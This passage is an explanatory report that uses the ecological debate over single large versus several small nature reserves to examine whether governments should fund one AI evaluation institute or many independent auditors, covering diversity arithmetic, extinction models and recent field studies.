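# One large government institute or many small auditors for AI: what the ecology of nature reserves can and cannot tell us

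## The question and the terms needed to ask it

In conservation biology, SLOSS stands for "single large or several small", a question about how to design nature reserves. A planner with money for 1,000 hectares can buy one reserve of that size or, say, ten reserves of 100 hectares each, and wants to know which choice protects more species. Governments that want independent knowledge of what advanced AI systems can do face a similar choice. They have limited expert staff, computing power and access to companies' models, and can put all of these into one public institute or divide them among many small independent auditors.

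The biologist Jared Diamond proposed in 1975 that a single large reserve should hold more species than several small ones of the same total area, and the rule became standard in conservation planning after the International Union for Conservation of Nature adopted it in 1980. Daniel Simberloff and Lawrence Abele had already objected, in 1976, that the theory behind the rule favours neither a single large reserve nor several small ones. Fahrig, Watling and colleagues, in *Resolving the SLOSS dilemma for biodiversity conservation*, trace this history and report that most field studies since then have found more species in the several small patches. Gonçalves-Souza, Chase and colleagues (2025), in *Species turnover does not rescue biodiversity in fragmented landscapes*, reached the opposite conclusion from 37 studies on six continents. Ecologists therefore have not settled which arrangement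 holds more species, but they have worded the question carefully, which people debating AI auditors have not yet done.

### Who tests AI systems, and what they test

A developer is a company, such as OpenAI, that trains AI models or substantially extends what they can do. An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. For example, an evaluator worried about cyber attacks might give a model a deliberately insecure computer network and record how far the model gets in breaking into it. The evaluator might then test whether prompts can get the publicly released version, which should refuse such requests, to do the same.

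An audit covers more than an evaluation of a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. A model can pass every test while the company that owns it remains unsafe. For example, the model may have excellent safeguards but be stored on a poorly guarded server, so that a thief can copy it and remove them. A company may also run a powerful model internally for months before anyone outside can test it. The paper uses the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of drawing a conclusion about the whole from an examination of one component. It also uses "evaluation" more loosely, for any measurement of a model or of the organisation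 behind it. Limiting the word to tests of the model itself keeps evaluations distinct from audits.

An auditor is an organisation outside the developer that does either kind of work. METR, an American non-profit, is one example. Brundage and colleagues cite its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. As this example shows, organisations now called auditors often test models but do not audit companies in the full sense.

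An institute is a government body that evaluates models with its own staff. The British AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. It studies, among other things, how much AI systems can help with cyber attacks and how reliably they behave as their makers intend. It is not a regulator, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers and wants to contribute expertise to shared standards.

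The institute also lists access to leading models before their release, but this access is less secure than its budget. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that the two companies might not let the institute test their new models, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time within a month. Without a law to rely on, a government cannot decide how many models its testers see, even though it can decide how many testers it employs.

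### Two ponds

In ecology, a patch is a piece of habitat surrounded by land or water that a given species cannot live in. For a water snail, a pond in a field is a patch. Suppose a field has two ponds. The larger holds frogs, newts, snails and water beetles, and the smaller holds only frogs and newts.

Alpha diversity is the number of species in one patch, so it is four in the large pond and two in the small one. Gamma diversity is the number of species across all patches. Here it is four, because the small pond adds no new species. Beta diversity is the difference in species between patches. Ecologists measure it in several ways, and a simple one is to divide gamma by the average alpha, which gives 4/3 here. For two ponds, this measure ranges from 1, when they have the same species, to 2, when they have no species in common.

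These ponds show nestedness, a pattern in which the species in a small patch are a subset of those in a large one. If dragonflies replaced the newts in the small pond, the alphas would still be four and two, but gamma would rise to five and beta to about 1.67. A planner who protected the small pond would then save a species that the large pond lacks.

Beta diversity was above 1 even in the nested case, since two patches can differ simply because one has fewer species. *Evaluating multiple spatial scales to understand the distribution of anuran beta diversity*, a study of frogs and toads in Brazil, follows the ecologist Andrés Baselga in splitting beta diversity into nestedness, where the poorer site merely lacks some of the richer site's species, and replacement, where each site has species that the other lacks. Only replacement raises gamma above the number of species in the richest patch.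 Similarly, two auditors may submit very different reports on the same model because they looked in different places, or because one found only half of what the other did.

### The total stays fixed

With these terms the SLOSS question has an exact form. Take a set of patches whose areas add up to a total A, list the species in each patch, and count every species that appears on at least one list. That count is the gamma diversity of the set. The question is whether the count is higher for a set of one or a few large patches or for a set of many small ones, when A is the same for both. For two patches the count is

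γ = α₁ + α₂ − s

where s is the number of species that the patches share. The overlap therefore matters as much as the richness of each patch.

One large patch generally holds more species than one small patch. Nobody disputes this, and Fahrig and colleagues agree that a planner who must choose between the two should usually protect the large one. But this does not determine whether the large patch holds more species than several small ones with the same total area. Suppose the 1,000-hectare reserve holds 100 species and each of the ten 100-hectare reserves holds 60. If the small reserves all have the same 60 species, they hold 60 in total, fewer than the large reserve. If their species differ enough, they hold more than 100 in total.

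Applied to AI, the condition means comparing one institute of 100 testers with ten firms of ten testers each. The institute will almost certainly find more flaws in a model than any one of those firms, but that is no reason to prefer it to all ten together.

Holding the total area fixed is hard in practice, both for planners and for field researchers. The planner at the start had a sum of money, and equal sums do not always buy equal areas, because a few large patches are often cheaper to acquire and manage than many small ones, as Fahrig and colleagues note. Gonçalves-Souza and colleagues compared continuous forests of 1,000 to 300,000 hectares with fragmented landscapes next to them. The fragmented landscapes tended to contain less forest in total, so the researchers had to correct for the difference statistically. How to make that correction is still one of the main disagreements between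 ecologists on the two sides.

When a government divides a given AI evaluation budget among ten auditors, it probably buys fewer hours of testing, because each auditor needs its own secure workplace, contracts with developers and management. But division can increase total access, since ten auditors can all query the same model on the same day, whereas a hectare can belong to only one reserve. A fair comparison therefore has to hold the budget fixed and let testing hours and access vary.

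### Three arrangements

Suppose a government can pay for 100 technical staff, roughly the number at the British institute. It could organise them in at least three ways.

One large institute would employ all 100 staff. With unlinked small auditors, ten organisations would employ ten people each, choose their own methods and exchange nothing. With small auditors tied to a core, a central public body (the core) might employ 20 people and eight auditors ten each. The core may set standards, license auditors, assign them to developers and pool their reports, though it need not do all of these.

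Most existing proposals have a core of some kind. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the accountants of listed companies in the United States. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes and criticizes plans in which the state sets safety outcomes and licenses private verifiers to compete in certifying developers.

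An ecologist would class a core with many auditors as a mixed design, not as "several small", and ecologists have begun to treat mixtures as an option in their own right. In *Single large AND several small habitat patches*, Szangolies, Rohwäder and Jeltsch (2022) point to recent evidence for the value of small habitats, which may have fewer predators and competitors or serve as stepping stones for moving animals. They do not conclude that large patches are dispensable. So even if several small patches reliably held more species than one large patch, that finding would apply most directly to the unlinked auditors, and the case for a core would need separate support.

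It would also depend on what the core does. A core that tests models with its own 20 people resembles a larger patch among smaller ones. If it only licenses auditors and pools their reports, it resembles the agency that manages the reserves, and the SLOSS question does not cover that agency.

### The correspondences, as a hypothesis

City planners have borrowed SLOSS for the layout of urban green space, but nobody appears to have published a comparison between reserve design and AI oversight. Brundage and colleagues draw lessons from other industries with mature inspection systems, such as financial auditing and consumer-product testing. The correspondences in the following table are therefore original to this report. They are a hypothesis that none of the ecologists or policy researchers named so far has proposed or endorsed.

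| In reserve design | In AI evaluation | What has to be true for the match to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Total area of habitat | Total staff, computing power and model access | Divided resources still buy useful testing |
| Patch | Auditor | Auditors work separately enough to differ |
| Species present in a patch | Serious flaws that an auditor finds | Lists of flaws combine as lists of species do |
| Gamma diversity | Coverage: the share of a model's serious flaws that at least one evaluator finds | Someone collects and compares the lists |
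| Nestedness | Small auditors find only what a large institute finds anyway | Size decides which flaws an auditor can find |
| Migration between patches | Exchange of methods and findings | Exchange helps auditors without making them all alike |

The match between species and flaws is the shakiest, because a species lives in its patch and may disappear with it, while a flaw is in the model that every auditor examines and remains there if an auditor closes. In this respect an auditor is more like a team of naturalists surveying a pond than like the pond itself. The arithmetic of overlapping lists still applies, since it works the same way whether the lists record residents or discoveries. However, the ecological explanations of why the lists differ do not apply, because they concern extinction, colonisation and the variety of habitats. Explanations of why auditors' lists differ would have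 to come from evidence about auditors.

Coverage is also hard to measure because it is a share of an unknown total. With enough effort, a naturalist can list nearly all the birds in a forest, but nobody has a complete list of the flaws in an AI model. Researchers can still observe which of two arrangements found more flaws, if both examined the same model and someone pooled the results. Flaws also differ greatly in importance. One that lets an amateur build a weapon outweighs many that produce rude answers. Reserve planners face a milder form of this problem, because some large animals survive only in large areas of habitat, and a count of species gives them no extra weight. The counterpart in AI would be a serious flaw that only a large, well-equipped team could find.

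The table has no row for incentives because nothing in reserve design corresponds to them. A developer may be able to choose its auditor, pay it, mislead it or forbid it to publish.

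## Why several small patches can hold more species than one large one

Diamond's 1975 rule came out of the theory of island biogeography, which the ecologists Robert MacArthur and E. O. Wilson had developed in the 1960s to explain why some islands have more species than others. John Terborgh, and Wilson with Edwin Willis, published similar advice on reserves in the same year. All three papers treated a nature reserve as if it were an island in the ocean, as Simberloff observed in *Conservation Biology and Fragility of Island Ecosystems* (1994). Their argument runs as follows:

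1. For a species that cannot live on farmland, a reserve amid farms is an island.
2. The number of species on an island settles at the level where new species arrive as fast as established ones die out.
3. Species die out more slowly on a large island, because their populations there are larger, so a large island settles at a higher number.
4. A new reserve starts with more species than it can keep, since it was recently part of a larger habitat, and it gradually loses the surplus.
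5. Dividing the reserve makes each part lose more species, so a planner should keep it whole.

Once an island reaches its balance, the number of species stays roughly constant but the species themselves change. According to a biology textbook from Macmillan, each new arrival is matched by the extinction of a species already there. Simberloff (1976) notes that, on this theory, a large island should hold more species than a small one even if its habitats are no more varied, because fewer of its species die out.

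The theory explains why a large reserve keeps more species than a small one. But it supports keeping a reserve whole only if the small reserves would lose largely the same species, and the balance between arrivals and extinctions does not guarantee that.

Simberloff and Abele (1976), in *Island Biogeography Theory and Conservation Practice*, concluded that the largest possible single area can be the wrong choice under a variety of biologically feasible conditions. They added that because conservation programmes are expensive and hard to reverse, planners should hesitate to base them on a theory that ecologists had not tested enough. Diamond and Terborgh replied the same year, arguing in part that small reserves tend to lose the same species, those that need a lot of space.

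### How much overlap is too much

Ecologists often describe the link between area and species with the formula

S = cA^z

where S is the number of species, A is the area, c is a constant that depends on the region and the kind of organism, and z determines how quickly the number of species rises with area. Take z = 0.25, a common textbook value. Half the area then holds 0.5^0.25, or about 84%, of the species in the whole.

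Suppose one large reserve holds 100 species, so that each of two reserves half its size holds 84. The two smaller reserves have 168 entries on their species lists in total, so together they hold more than 100 species if they share fewer than 68, which is about 81% of the species in each.

For other values of z, the critical share for two halves is 2 − 2^z. Per Square Mile's *Nature's burning library* (2012) gives the rule of thumb that an island a tenth the size has half as many species, which corresponds to a z of about 0.30 and a critical share of 77%. The small reserves have to differ more when species numbers rise more steeply with area.

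The same reasoning works for any number of equal patches. With z at 0.25, each of ten patches holds 56% of the species that one large patch would hold. Together, the ten hold more species than the large patch if the average species among them occurs in less than 56% of the patches. The species-area formula gives the 56% but not the number of patches in which the average species occurs, so Simberloff and Abele could accept island biogeography and still reject the rule that Diamond drew from it.

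The same arithmetic applies to auditors' lists of flaws, but the value of z from ecology does not carry over. To find the equivalent of the 81% figure for AI evaluation, somebody would have to measure how the number of flaws found grows with the size of a testing team.

### Species now or species later

Simberloff and Abele also compared mangrove islands and found more species on several small ones than on a single large one. Terborgh objected that a nearby mainland had kept supplying the islands with colonists, whereas Diamond's argument assumed that people would eventually destroy all the habitat outside the reserves. Without a mainland, some species on the small islands might have disappeared.

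*Long-Term Persistence of Species and the SLOSS Problem* (Ovaskainen, 2002) sorts the literature by what each study tried to maximise, and these different aims explain much of the apparent contradiction. The early theoretical papers were about how many species would eventually survive, and they favoured one large reserve. Most field studies count the species present today, and most of these favour several small reserves. A reserve can have a high count this year even if it will lose a third of its species over the next century.

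The ecologist Cole argued in 1981 that one large site generally contains more species than several small ones. Simberloff and Abele (1982), in *Refuge Design and Island Biogeographic Theory*, replied that published data contradicted this. But data on the species a site holds now cannot fully answer a claim about those it will hold in the future, so the causes of extinction also matter.

### Chance deaths and fires

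A small population can die out by chance alone, because random variation in births and deaths may not average out as it does in a large one. Ecologists call this variation demographic stochasticity.

For example, suppose 20 animals live in one reserve and each has an even chance of dying in a given year before it breeds. If at least one survives, the population recovers to 20 by the next year. All 20 will die in the same year about once in a million years, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. If the animals are instead split among five isolated reserves, with four in each, a reserve has a 1 in 16 chance of losing all four in any year. An empty reserve stays empty because no animals arrive from elsewhere, and on average the last of the five is empty after about 36 years.

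The result changes if fire is the only danger and each reserve, whatever its size, has a 1 in 16 chance per year of a fire that kills every animal in it. The species then survives for 16 years on average in the single reserve and again for about 36 in the five isolated ones. If survivors can cross to the burnt reserves and refill them within the year, the species disappears only when all five burn in the same year, which again happens about once in a million years.

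| Cause of death | One reserve | Five isolated reserves | Five reserves that survivors can refill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual bad luck | About 1 million years | 36 years | About 1 million years |
| Fire | 16 years | 36 years | About 1 million years |

The numbers are invented, and the last column assumes that no animal dies moving between reserves. But Ovaskainen draws the same contrast from the mathematical literature. If populations go extinct only through the bad luck of individuals, a population's lifetime grows exponentially with its size, which favours one large patch. If catastrophes kill populations of any size, the species does better in many small patches, though most real species face both dangers.

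### Other reasons to prefer one large patch

Some species cannot persist below a certain area. Gurd and colleagues (2001) estimated the minimum for the mammals of eastern North America at about 5,037 square kilometres, and few of the region's 2,355 reserves are that large. If species differ in the area they need, the smallest patches lose the most demanding species and medium-sized ones lose somewhat fewer, which produces nestedness.

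Edges also do harm. A square reserve of 1,000 hectares has about 12.6 kilometres of edge, while ten square reserves of 100 hectares have 40 kilometres in total. If heat, wind and farmland predators penetrate 100 metres, the large reserve keeps about 880 hectares of undisturbed interior and the ten small ones keep 640 in total. This loss matters most for species that avoid edges. Animals that do cross edges are more likely to wander out of small patches and may die in hostile surroundings.

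Fahrig and colleagues warn that harm near the edges of patches doesn't show that several small patches hold fewer species than one large one. Even if certain forest birds do badly near edges, several small forests could hold more species of such birds than one large forest, because differences between patches could outweigh the harm inside each one. Researchers would have to count species over whole landscapes to find out.

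### Reasons to prefer several small patches

Spreading risk across patches protects species from competitors and predators as well as from fires. A weak competitor may survive in a patch that a stronger one has not reached, and prey may escape to patches that have no predators. This helps only if the stronger competitor or predator moves between patches less readily than the species it threatens. Recent theory supports the basic idea. *Weak dispersal and landscape size inevitably promote local biodiversity in heterogeneous metacommunities* shows mathematically that competing species coexist more easily when there are more patches and the species move little between them.

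Small patches also tend to include a greater variety of habitats. Most species live in clumps, partly because the conditions they depend on, such as soil type, are clumped, and partly because offspring often settle near their parents. Many small reserves cut from a continuous forest will therefore overlap more clumps than a few large reserves of the same total area, which take in a few clumps whole. In an illustration by Fahrig and colleagues, two large patches contain three species, while eight small patches of the same total area contain five, or nine if they are further apart.

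This effect appears as soon as the habitat is divided, before any population has grown or died out. Fahrig and colleagues therefore expect it by default, though other processes may strengthen or reverse it. The patches may become even more different over the years as vegetation recovers along different paths after a disturbance. An exception occurs when only a large patch contains a certain habitat, such as the high ground on a large island.

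This mechanism comes closest of the ecological ones to having a counterpart in AI evaluation, because it does not depend on births, deaths or migration. If flaws cluster by subject, ten auditors who each study a different subject should reach more clusters than a team that studies only one or two. However, a large institute can assign its own staff to ten subjects, whereas a large reserve cannot rearrange its land. The benefit would come from the variety of subjects examined, which separate organisations might make more likely but are not needed to achieve.

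Several small patches may also receive more colonists. Their longer total edge intercepts more moving animals, and more habitat of the same kind lies within reach of at least one of them. Scattered patches can also help animals that need two kinds of habitat. Many frogs and newts, for example, breed in wetlands and feed on higher ground, which is easier to reach when the wetlands are spread over many small sites. Small patches can therefore gain animals across their long edges as well as lose them, and the balance depends on how many animals survive the journey.

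When small patches are further apart, their habitats vary more, so they have fewer species in common. But fewer animals can travel between them to recolonize a patch after a local extinction.

### The SLOSS cube

Fahrig and colleagues organise these mechanisms into a "SLOSS cube". Its three dimensions are how often individuals move between patches, how much species' survival depends on spreading risk, and how much habitats vary across the landscape. Each study of a group of species in a region is one point in the cube. They predict that one or a few large patches will reliably hold more species than several small ones only when all three are low.

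When animals rarely move between patches, a small population that dies out by chance is not replaced. If fires and natural enemies are also unimportant, dividing the habitat gives little protection. And if the habitat is the same everywhere, ten small patches contain no kind of habitat that one large patch lacks. When all three conditions hold, several small patches have only disadvantages. They have at least one advantage if animals move often, if fires and enemies are important, or if the habitat varies.

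Few groups of species are likely to meet all the conditions. A sedentary beetle might, if it competes well, has few enemies, and lives in uniform, rarely disturbed woodland scattered far apart among intensive farms. Evolution may make such groups rarer still. Fahrig and colleagues cite simulations in which species whose populations die out and are not replaced either disappear altogether or evolve to move more.

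The cube is a hypothesis, and nobody had tested the full combination of conditions across a range of ecosystems when it was proposed. Theory alone does not imply that all three must be low. That requirement was added partly because so few field comparisons had found more species in one large patch than in several small ones, even where one or two of the conditions held. Because those comparisons helped shape the cube, they cannot independently confirm it.

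The paper calls for a proper test of Diamond's rule, with many studies of species and regions in the critical corner. Each study should compare whole landscapes with equal amounts of habitat but different patch sizes. The patches should have existed for several generations of the species studied, so that the extinctions Terborgh worried about have had time to occur. If large patches usually hold more species under these conditions, planners could keep the rule for such cases. If several small patches hold as many species or more even there, the paper recommends abandoning the rule.

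Even given the first result, Fahrig and colleagues would recommend mainly small patches with a few large ones, rather than one large reserve, as the general policy for protecting biodiversity as a whole, because most species would benefit from the small patches and a minority would need the large ones. To make a similar case for a core that tests AI models alongside small auditors, its supporters would have to show that only a large team can find certain serious flaws.

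### An intermediate number of patches

Ovaskainen modelled the whole range from one patch to very many, asking how to divide a fixed amount of habitat so that a single species survives as long as possible. The species forms a metapopulation, a set of local populations linked by migration, which lets the species resettle empty patches.

The model divides a total area A₀ into n equal patches of area A = A₀/n. Larger patches lose their populations less often, send out more migrants and attract more of them. Ovaskainen adds up the strengths of these three effects in one number, ζ (zeta), the patch area scaling factor. If ζ is 2, halving a patch's area cuts its contribution to the species' survival to a quarter.

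The model then gives the metapopulation capacity λ, which measures how well the whole network can sustain the species:

λ ≈ n^(1−ζ) × A₀^ζ × f(d)

Here f(d) reflects how easily migrants cross the distance d between patches. If ζ is above 1, λ falls as n rises, so fewer, larger patches are better. The exact formula puts the maximum at two or three patches rather than one, because a single patch in this model has no neighbour from which migrants could resettle it. If ζ is below 1, many small patches are better.

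A high capacity does not by itself ensure a long survival, because a network of three patches may lose all three populations in a run of bad luck. The expected time to extinction grows roughly as

exp[n(δ̂ − 1 − ln δ̂)]

where δ̂ is the species' ratio of extinction to colonisation rates, δ, divided by λ. The term in brackets after n measures how strongly the network recovers from losses. It is zero when δ̂ is 1, the point at which the species can barely persist, and grows as λ rises above that threshold. Dividing the habitat further increases n, so more patches have to be empty at once for the species to disappear. But if ζ is above 1, it also lowers λ and weakens recovery. The best number lies where a further patch would cost as much in recovery as it gains in safety.

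In Ovaskainen's reference case, with ζ = 1.5, δ = 1, A₀ = 5 and no loss of migrants over distance, capacity is highest with three patches. By an approximate formula, survival is longest with about 25. Raising ζ to 2 cuts that number to about six, and reducing the total habitat by a fifth, with ζ back at 1.5, cuts it to about 13. Scarce habitat favors fewer, larger patches because small ones cannot sustain the species long enough for migrants to colonize other patches.

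Ovaskainen judges from studies of shrews, butterflies, birds and pikas (small relatives of rabbits) that ζ usually lies between 1 and 2, and concludes that an intermediate number of patches is typically best for long survival. The evidence for that range is thin. For example, Ovaskainen's own estimates for butterflies are 0.32 for extinction, 0.28 for emigration and 0.44 for immigration. These add up to a ζ of 1.04, barely above the value at which having as many patches as possible becomes best.

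Fahrig and colleagues cite this work as predicting that a moderate number of medium-sized patches will often hold the most species. That goes beyond the model, which covers only one species, and the best number of patches for a shrew may be wrong for a butterfly.

A more serious limitation is the assumption that patches lose their populations independently. If one drought empties ten patches together, they protect the species little better than a single patch would. Ovaskainen warns that correlated losses can drastically reduce the effective number of patches. The same would apply to ten auditors who rely on the same testing software, since a fault in it could mislead them all.

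### What large reserves still do better

The critics of Diamond's rule accept several reasons for large reserves that are unrelated to the total number of species. These include lower costs and the needs of some large animals. Natural processes such as floods, fires and outbreaks of disease may also need space to run their full course. People sometimes kill top predators or fell valuable trees wherever they find them, and a large reserve may be the only place where such encounters are rare. Visitors seeking wilderness usually want a large area too.

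Ovaskainen cites a study of Japanese forests in which several small fragments contained the most plant species, but most of the rarest plants grew only in the largest fragments. A planner's choice between them would have depended on whether the goal was to protect the most species or the rarest ones.

Practical guidance often combines the two principles. The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Designing Reserves that Work* advises protecting each ecological region with more than one reserve, so that losing one does less harm, and suggests small reserves for particular sites such as seabird colonies and salt marshes. Elsewhere, a preference for large patches has led authorities to neglect small ones. Mexico, for example, pays landowners to preserve forest, but it raised the minimum area from 25 to 100 hectares, which excluded most of the country's remaining forest patches.

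Fahrig and colleagues would never cut up a continuous forest to create small reserves, because doing so destroys habitat. They also consider the total area protected more important than how it is divided. In the Steigerwald, a forest in southern Germany, they favour a national park of 10,000 hectares over a set of smaller areas totalling about 5,000 hectares, because the park would protect twice as much forest.

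## What field studies and experiments have found

The most direct test of Diamond's rule would compare two landscapes with the same total area of habitat, one in a single patch and the other in several. Ecologists seldom have such a pair, so most have used a method that needs only one landscape. James Quinn and Susan Harrison introduced it in 1988, and Fahrig and colleagues explain it.

Researchers list the species in every patch of a landscape, then plot the running total of species against the running total of area. They do this twice, once adding patches from smallest to largest and once from largest to smallest. If the curve that starts with the small patches is higher, several small patches hold more species than a few large ones of the same total area.

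For example, four patches might cover 10, 20, 30 and 60 hectares. If the smallest has 8 species, the next adds 5 new ones and the third adds 4, the three together have 17 species on 60 hectares. If the largest patch, which also covers 60 hectares, has only 14 species, the small patches hold more species on the same area. The two curves always meet at the end, here at 120 hectares, because both then include all four patches.

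Researchers can also express the gap between the curves as a single number, the saturation index. It runs from −1 to +1, and positive values mean that several small patches hold more species than a large one. *Conserving Tropical Tree Diversity and Forest Structure*, a study of trees in Mexico's Lacandona rainforest, uses this index.

Quinn and Harrison applied their method to published surveys. Wherever dividing the habitat had a consistent effect, the more divided habitat had more species. In 1982, Simberloff and Abele had similarly found no clear case of one large site having more species than several small ones.

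However, the large and small patches in these surveys lie in the same landscape. In the example, animals born in the 60-hectare patch may keep resettling the three small ones, so a planner who protected only the small patches might lose some of the 17 species. Fahrig and colleagues object that researchers have used such data to draw conclusions about landscapes with only small patches, although the surveys included no such landscapes.

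Uneven search effort can also bias the count. If an ecologist spends one day in each patch, the three small patches get three days in total and the large patch gets one, and ecologists usually find more species when they search for longer.

### Reviews of the field studies

Fahrig (2020), in *Why do several small patches hold more species than few large patches?*, reviewed studies published between 1976 and 2018 and looked separately at those in which researchers had searched each patch in proportion to its area. About 50% of these apparently unbiased comparisons found more species in several small patches, 40% found no difference and 10% found more in one or a few large patches. The advantage of small patches was somewhat greater in the full set of studies, probably because uneven search effort had exaggerated it.

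Such a tally gives a small survey as much weight as a big one, and a result of "no difference" may only mean that the survey was too small to detect one. Still, among comparisons that found a difference, several small patches did better about five times as often as a single large one, the opposite of what Diamond's rule predicts.

One possible explanation for this pattern is that small patches collect common species that can live almost anywhere. *Species accumulation in small–large vs large–small order* (Deane, 2022) lists this among the proposed explanations and notes that the cause remains largely unknown. If this fully explained the pattern, a high species count would be of little use to conservation, but Fahrig found the same pattern among groups of specialist species.

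Terborgh objected that small patches lose their species slowly. If so, large patches should hold more species than groups of small ones more often in landscapes that people broke up long ago, but Fahrig found no sign of this in the review. Large patches also did no better where the land between patches was more hostile. Five preliminary tests of theories about why groups of small patches often hold more species supported none of them, so ecologists know less about the cause of this pattern than about how common it is.

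In *Obstruction of biodiversity conservation by minimum patch size criteria*, Riva and Fahrig (2023) tested the pattern on much smaller patches than conservation agencies usually protect. About 85% of their patches were under 100 hectares, the minimum that Mexico's forest payments now require. Their data covered 4,401 species in 1,190 patches, grouped into 76 metacommunities. A metacommunity is a set of local communities that species may move between, such as the beetles in all the woods of one district.

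For each metacommunity, the researchers repeatedly drew patches from the data and recorded how quickly the species count rose with area. It rose faster with several small patches in 45.2% of cases and faster with a few large ones in 19.9%, with no clear difference in the remaining 35% or so. The share of cases favouring large patches was twice as high as in Fahrig's review. Because each metacommunity contained both large and small patches, the analysis has the same weakness as Quinn and Harrison's method.

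The result also differed between groups of species. *Protecting many small patches will maximize biodiversity conservation for most taxa*, an earlier version of Riva and Fahrig's paper, reported that plants, birds, mammals and invertebrates did better in many small patches, but amphibians and reptiles did better in large ones. The published version recommends protecting as many small patches as possible, plus a few large ones.

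The advantage may also be small. In a related analysis of 71 data sets, the same two ecologists estimated about 27 species in the most divided sets of patches and 24 in the least divided, for an average total area of 185 hectares. Protecting more land could easily add more than three species.

### An experiment without movement

Field surveys cannot easily separate the effects of movement, habitat and chance. In 2020 the ecologists Hammill and Clements published a laboratory experiment that removed the effects of movement and habitat. As Fahrig and colleagues describe it, the experiment used miniature ecosystems with 11 species at several levels of the food chain, where every patch had the same habitat and nothing could move between patches.

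Several small patches together still ended up with more species than large ones because fewer species died out across the whole set, as the spreading of risk would predict. Suppose a species has a 50% chance of surviving in the large patch. If extinctions in five small patches are independent, the species is more likely to survive in at least one of them when its chance in each is above about 13%, since at 13% the chance of dying out in all five is 0.87^5, or roughly 0.5.

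Several small patches can therefore hold more species than one large patch without links between them. Surveys of real islands support this. In Fahrig's review, 16 of 20 comparisons between islands favoured several small ones, even though few animals cross between islands and large islands probably have more varied habitats. Links may still be useful, and ecologists have tested them separately in corridor experiments.

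The experiment does not refute the SLOSS cube, which predicts that large patches do better only if spreading risk is also unimportant. An experiment on eleven species in a laboratory is also a narrow basis for a general rule. The result has little direct value for AI auditors because it arose from slower extinction, which has no counterpart among flaws in AI.

### Large forests compared with fragments

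Gonçalves-Souza and colleagues compared continuous forests with nearby fragmented landscapes, using 37 studies chosen from a database of 121. In the 28 studies that gave the size of the continuous forest, it averaged about 31,000 hectares, while the fragments averaged 148. The data covered 4,006 species, mostly plants and invertebrates, with only 33 amphibians or reptiles.

The number of sampling plots differed between landscapes, so the researchers analysed plots in pairs and averaged the results over all pairs in each landscape. For each pair, alpha diversity was the average number of species per plot, and gamma diversity was the number of species in both plots combined. In the fragmented landscapes, alpha diversity was 13.6% lower and gamma diversity was 12.1% lower.

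Beta diversity was higher among the fragments, as critics of Diamond's rule would expect, but not high enough to make up for the species missing from each plot. The fragments were also further apart, at 23.8 kilometres on average, compared with 19.4 for plots in continuous forest. When the researchers allowed for this by comparing only nearest neighbours, the difference in beta diversity disappeared.

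The 12.1% figure comes from plots taken in pairs, which limits what it can show about SLOSS, because a planner choosing a set of reserves needs to know the total number of species in the set. Two plots in fragments may have fewer species than two in continuous forest, while twenty plots in fragments have more than twenty in continuous forest, because each additional fragment keeps adding new species.

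A bigger difficulty is that the fragmented landscapes also have less forest, which would lower the number of species even if breaking up the forest did no harm. Ecologists therefore distinguish the combined effect of losing and dividing habitat from "fragmentation per se", the effect of dividing habitat when the total amount is equal. The second effect is the one that matters for SLOSS.

### Two models of the same data

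Gonçalves-Souza and colleagues tried to isolate this effect statistically. One of their main models has the form

diversity = b₀ + b₁F + uⱼ + vⱼH + error

Here F is 1 for a fragmented landscape and 0 for a continuous one, and H is the percentage of forest within two kilometres of the plots. The term uⱼ gives each study j its own starting level, since a survey of insects will find more species than a survey of monkeys. The term vⱼ lets the effect of forest amount differ between studies. The effect of fragmentation, b₁, was still negative for both alpha and gamma diversity.

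In 2026 a group led by Fahrig reanalysed the data with another model:

diversity = b₀ + b₁N + b₂H + uⱼ + error

N, the number of separate forest patches within two kilometres of the plots, replaces the label "fragmented" with a measurement on the same scale as H. This model also adds b₂, an effect of forest amount that all the studies share. In the first model, the study-specific effects vⱼ vary around zero, so b₁ can include part of any general benefit of having more forest.

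Fahrig's group reproduced the original result using the original analysis. With the new model, they found no effect of the number of patches on alpha, beta or gamma diversity. More forest was associated with higher alpha and gamma diversity on several of their measures.

Their main objection concerns scale. A circle with a radius of two kilometres covers about 1,260 hectares, a small part of a 31,000-hectare forest. Landscapes labelled "fragmented" may therefore also have less forest outside the circles, and the effect of that loss could appear in the first model as an effect of fragmentation. Fahrig's group could not test this directly because the data did not include the amount of forest across the larger landscapes.

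But Gonçalves-Souza and colleagues had also fitted a model with a shared effect of forest amount, and landscape type still mattered more than forest amount. This resolves the complaint about the missing b₂, but the objection about scale remains because the amount of forest in that model was also measured in circles around the plots.

### Why adding forest amount to the model may not be enough

In March 2026, Martínez-Lanfranco argued in *Habitat amount control is necessary but not sufficient* that the reanalysis had not settled the matter either. To separate the effects of amount and division, researchers need landscapes with similar amounts of forest but different numbers of patches, and the data contain very few of these.

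In 31 of the 37 pairs, the fragmented landscape had both less forest and more patches than the continuous one. The median difference in forest cover was 28 percentage points. The two landscapes were within five points of each other in only three pairs, and within ten in seven.

Suppose, for example, that nearly all schools with small classes are also rich. A statistician can put class size and wealth into the same equation and estimate the effect of each. But with so few poor schools that have small classes, the data provide little evidence about the effect of class size alone. An estimate near zero could mean that class size has no effect, or that the sample had too few such schools to detect one.

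Forest amount and number of patches passed the usual statistical checks. Their correlation was −0.67, just inside the conventional limit of 0.7. But this correlation measures only straight-line relationships, and the two were more closely related than it suggested. A straight line through the patch counts explained 45% of the variation in forest amount, while a flexible curve explained 70%.

The 37 studies establish that landscapes with less forest, in more pieces, have fewer species. Martínez-Lanfranco does not conclude that fragmentation itself is harmful. The shortage of comparable pairs also weakens the original claim that it is, and fitting several models to the same pairs does not fix that shortage.

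A government would create the same confusion if it replaced a public institute with small auditors and cut the total budget at the same time.

### An average that may hide opposite effects

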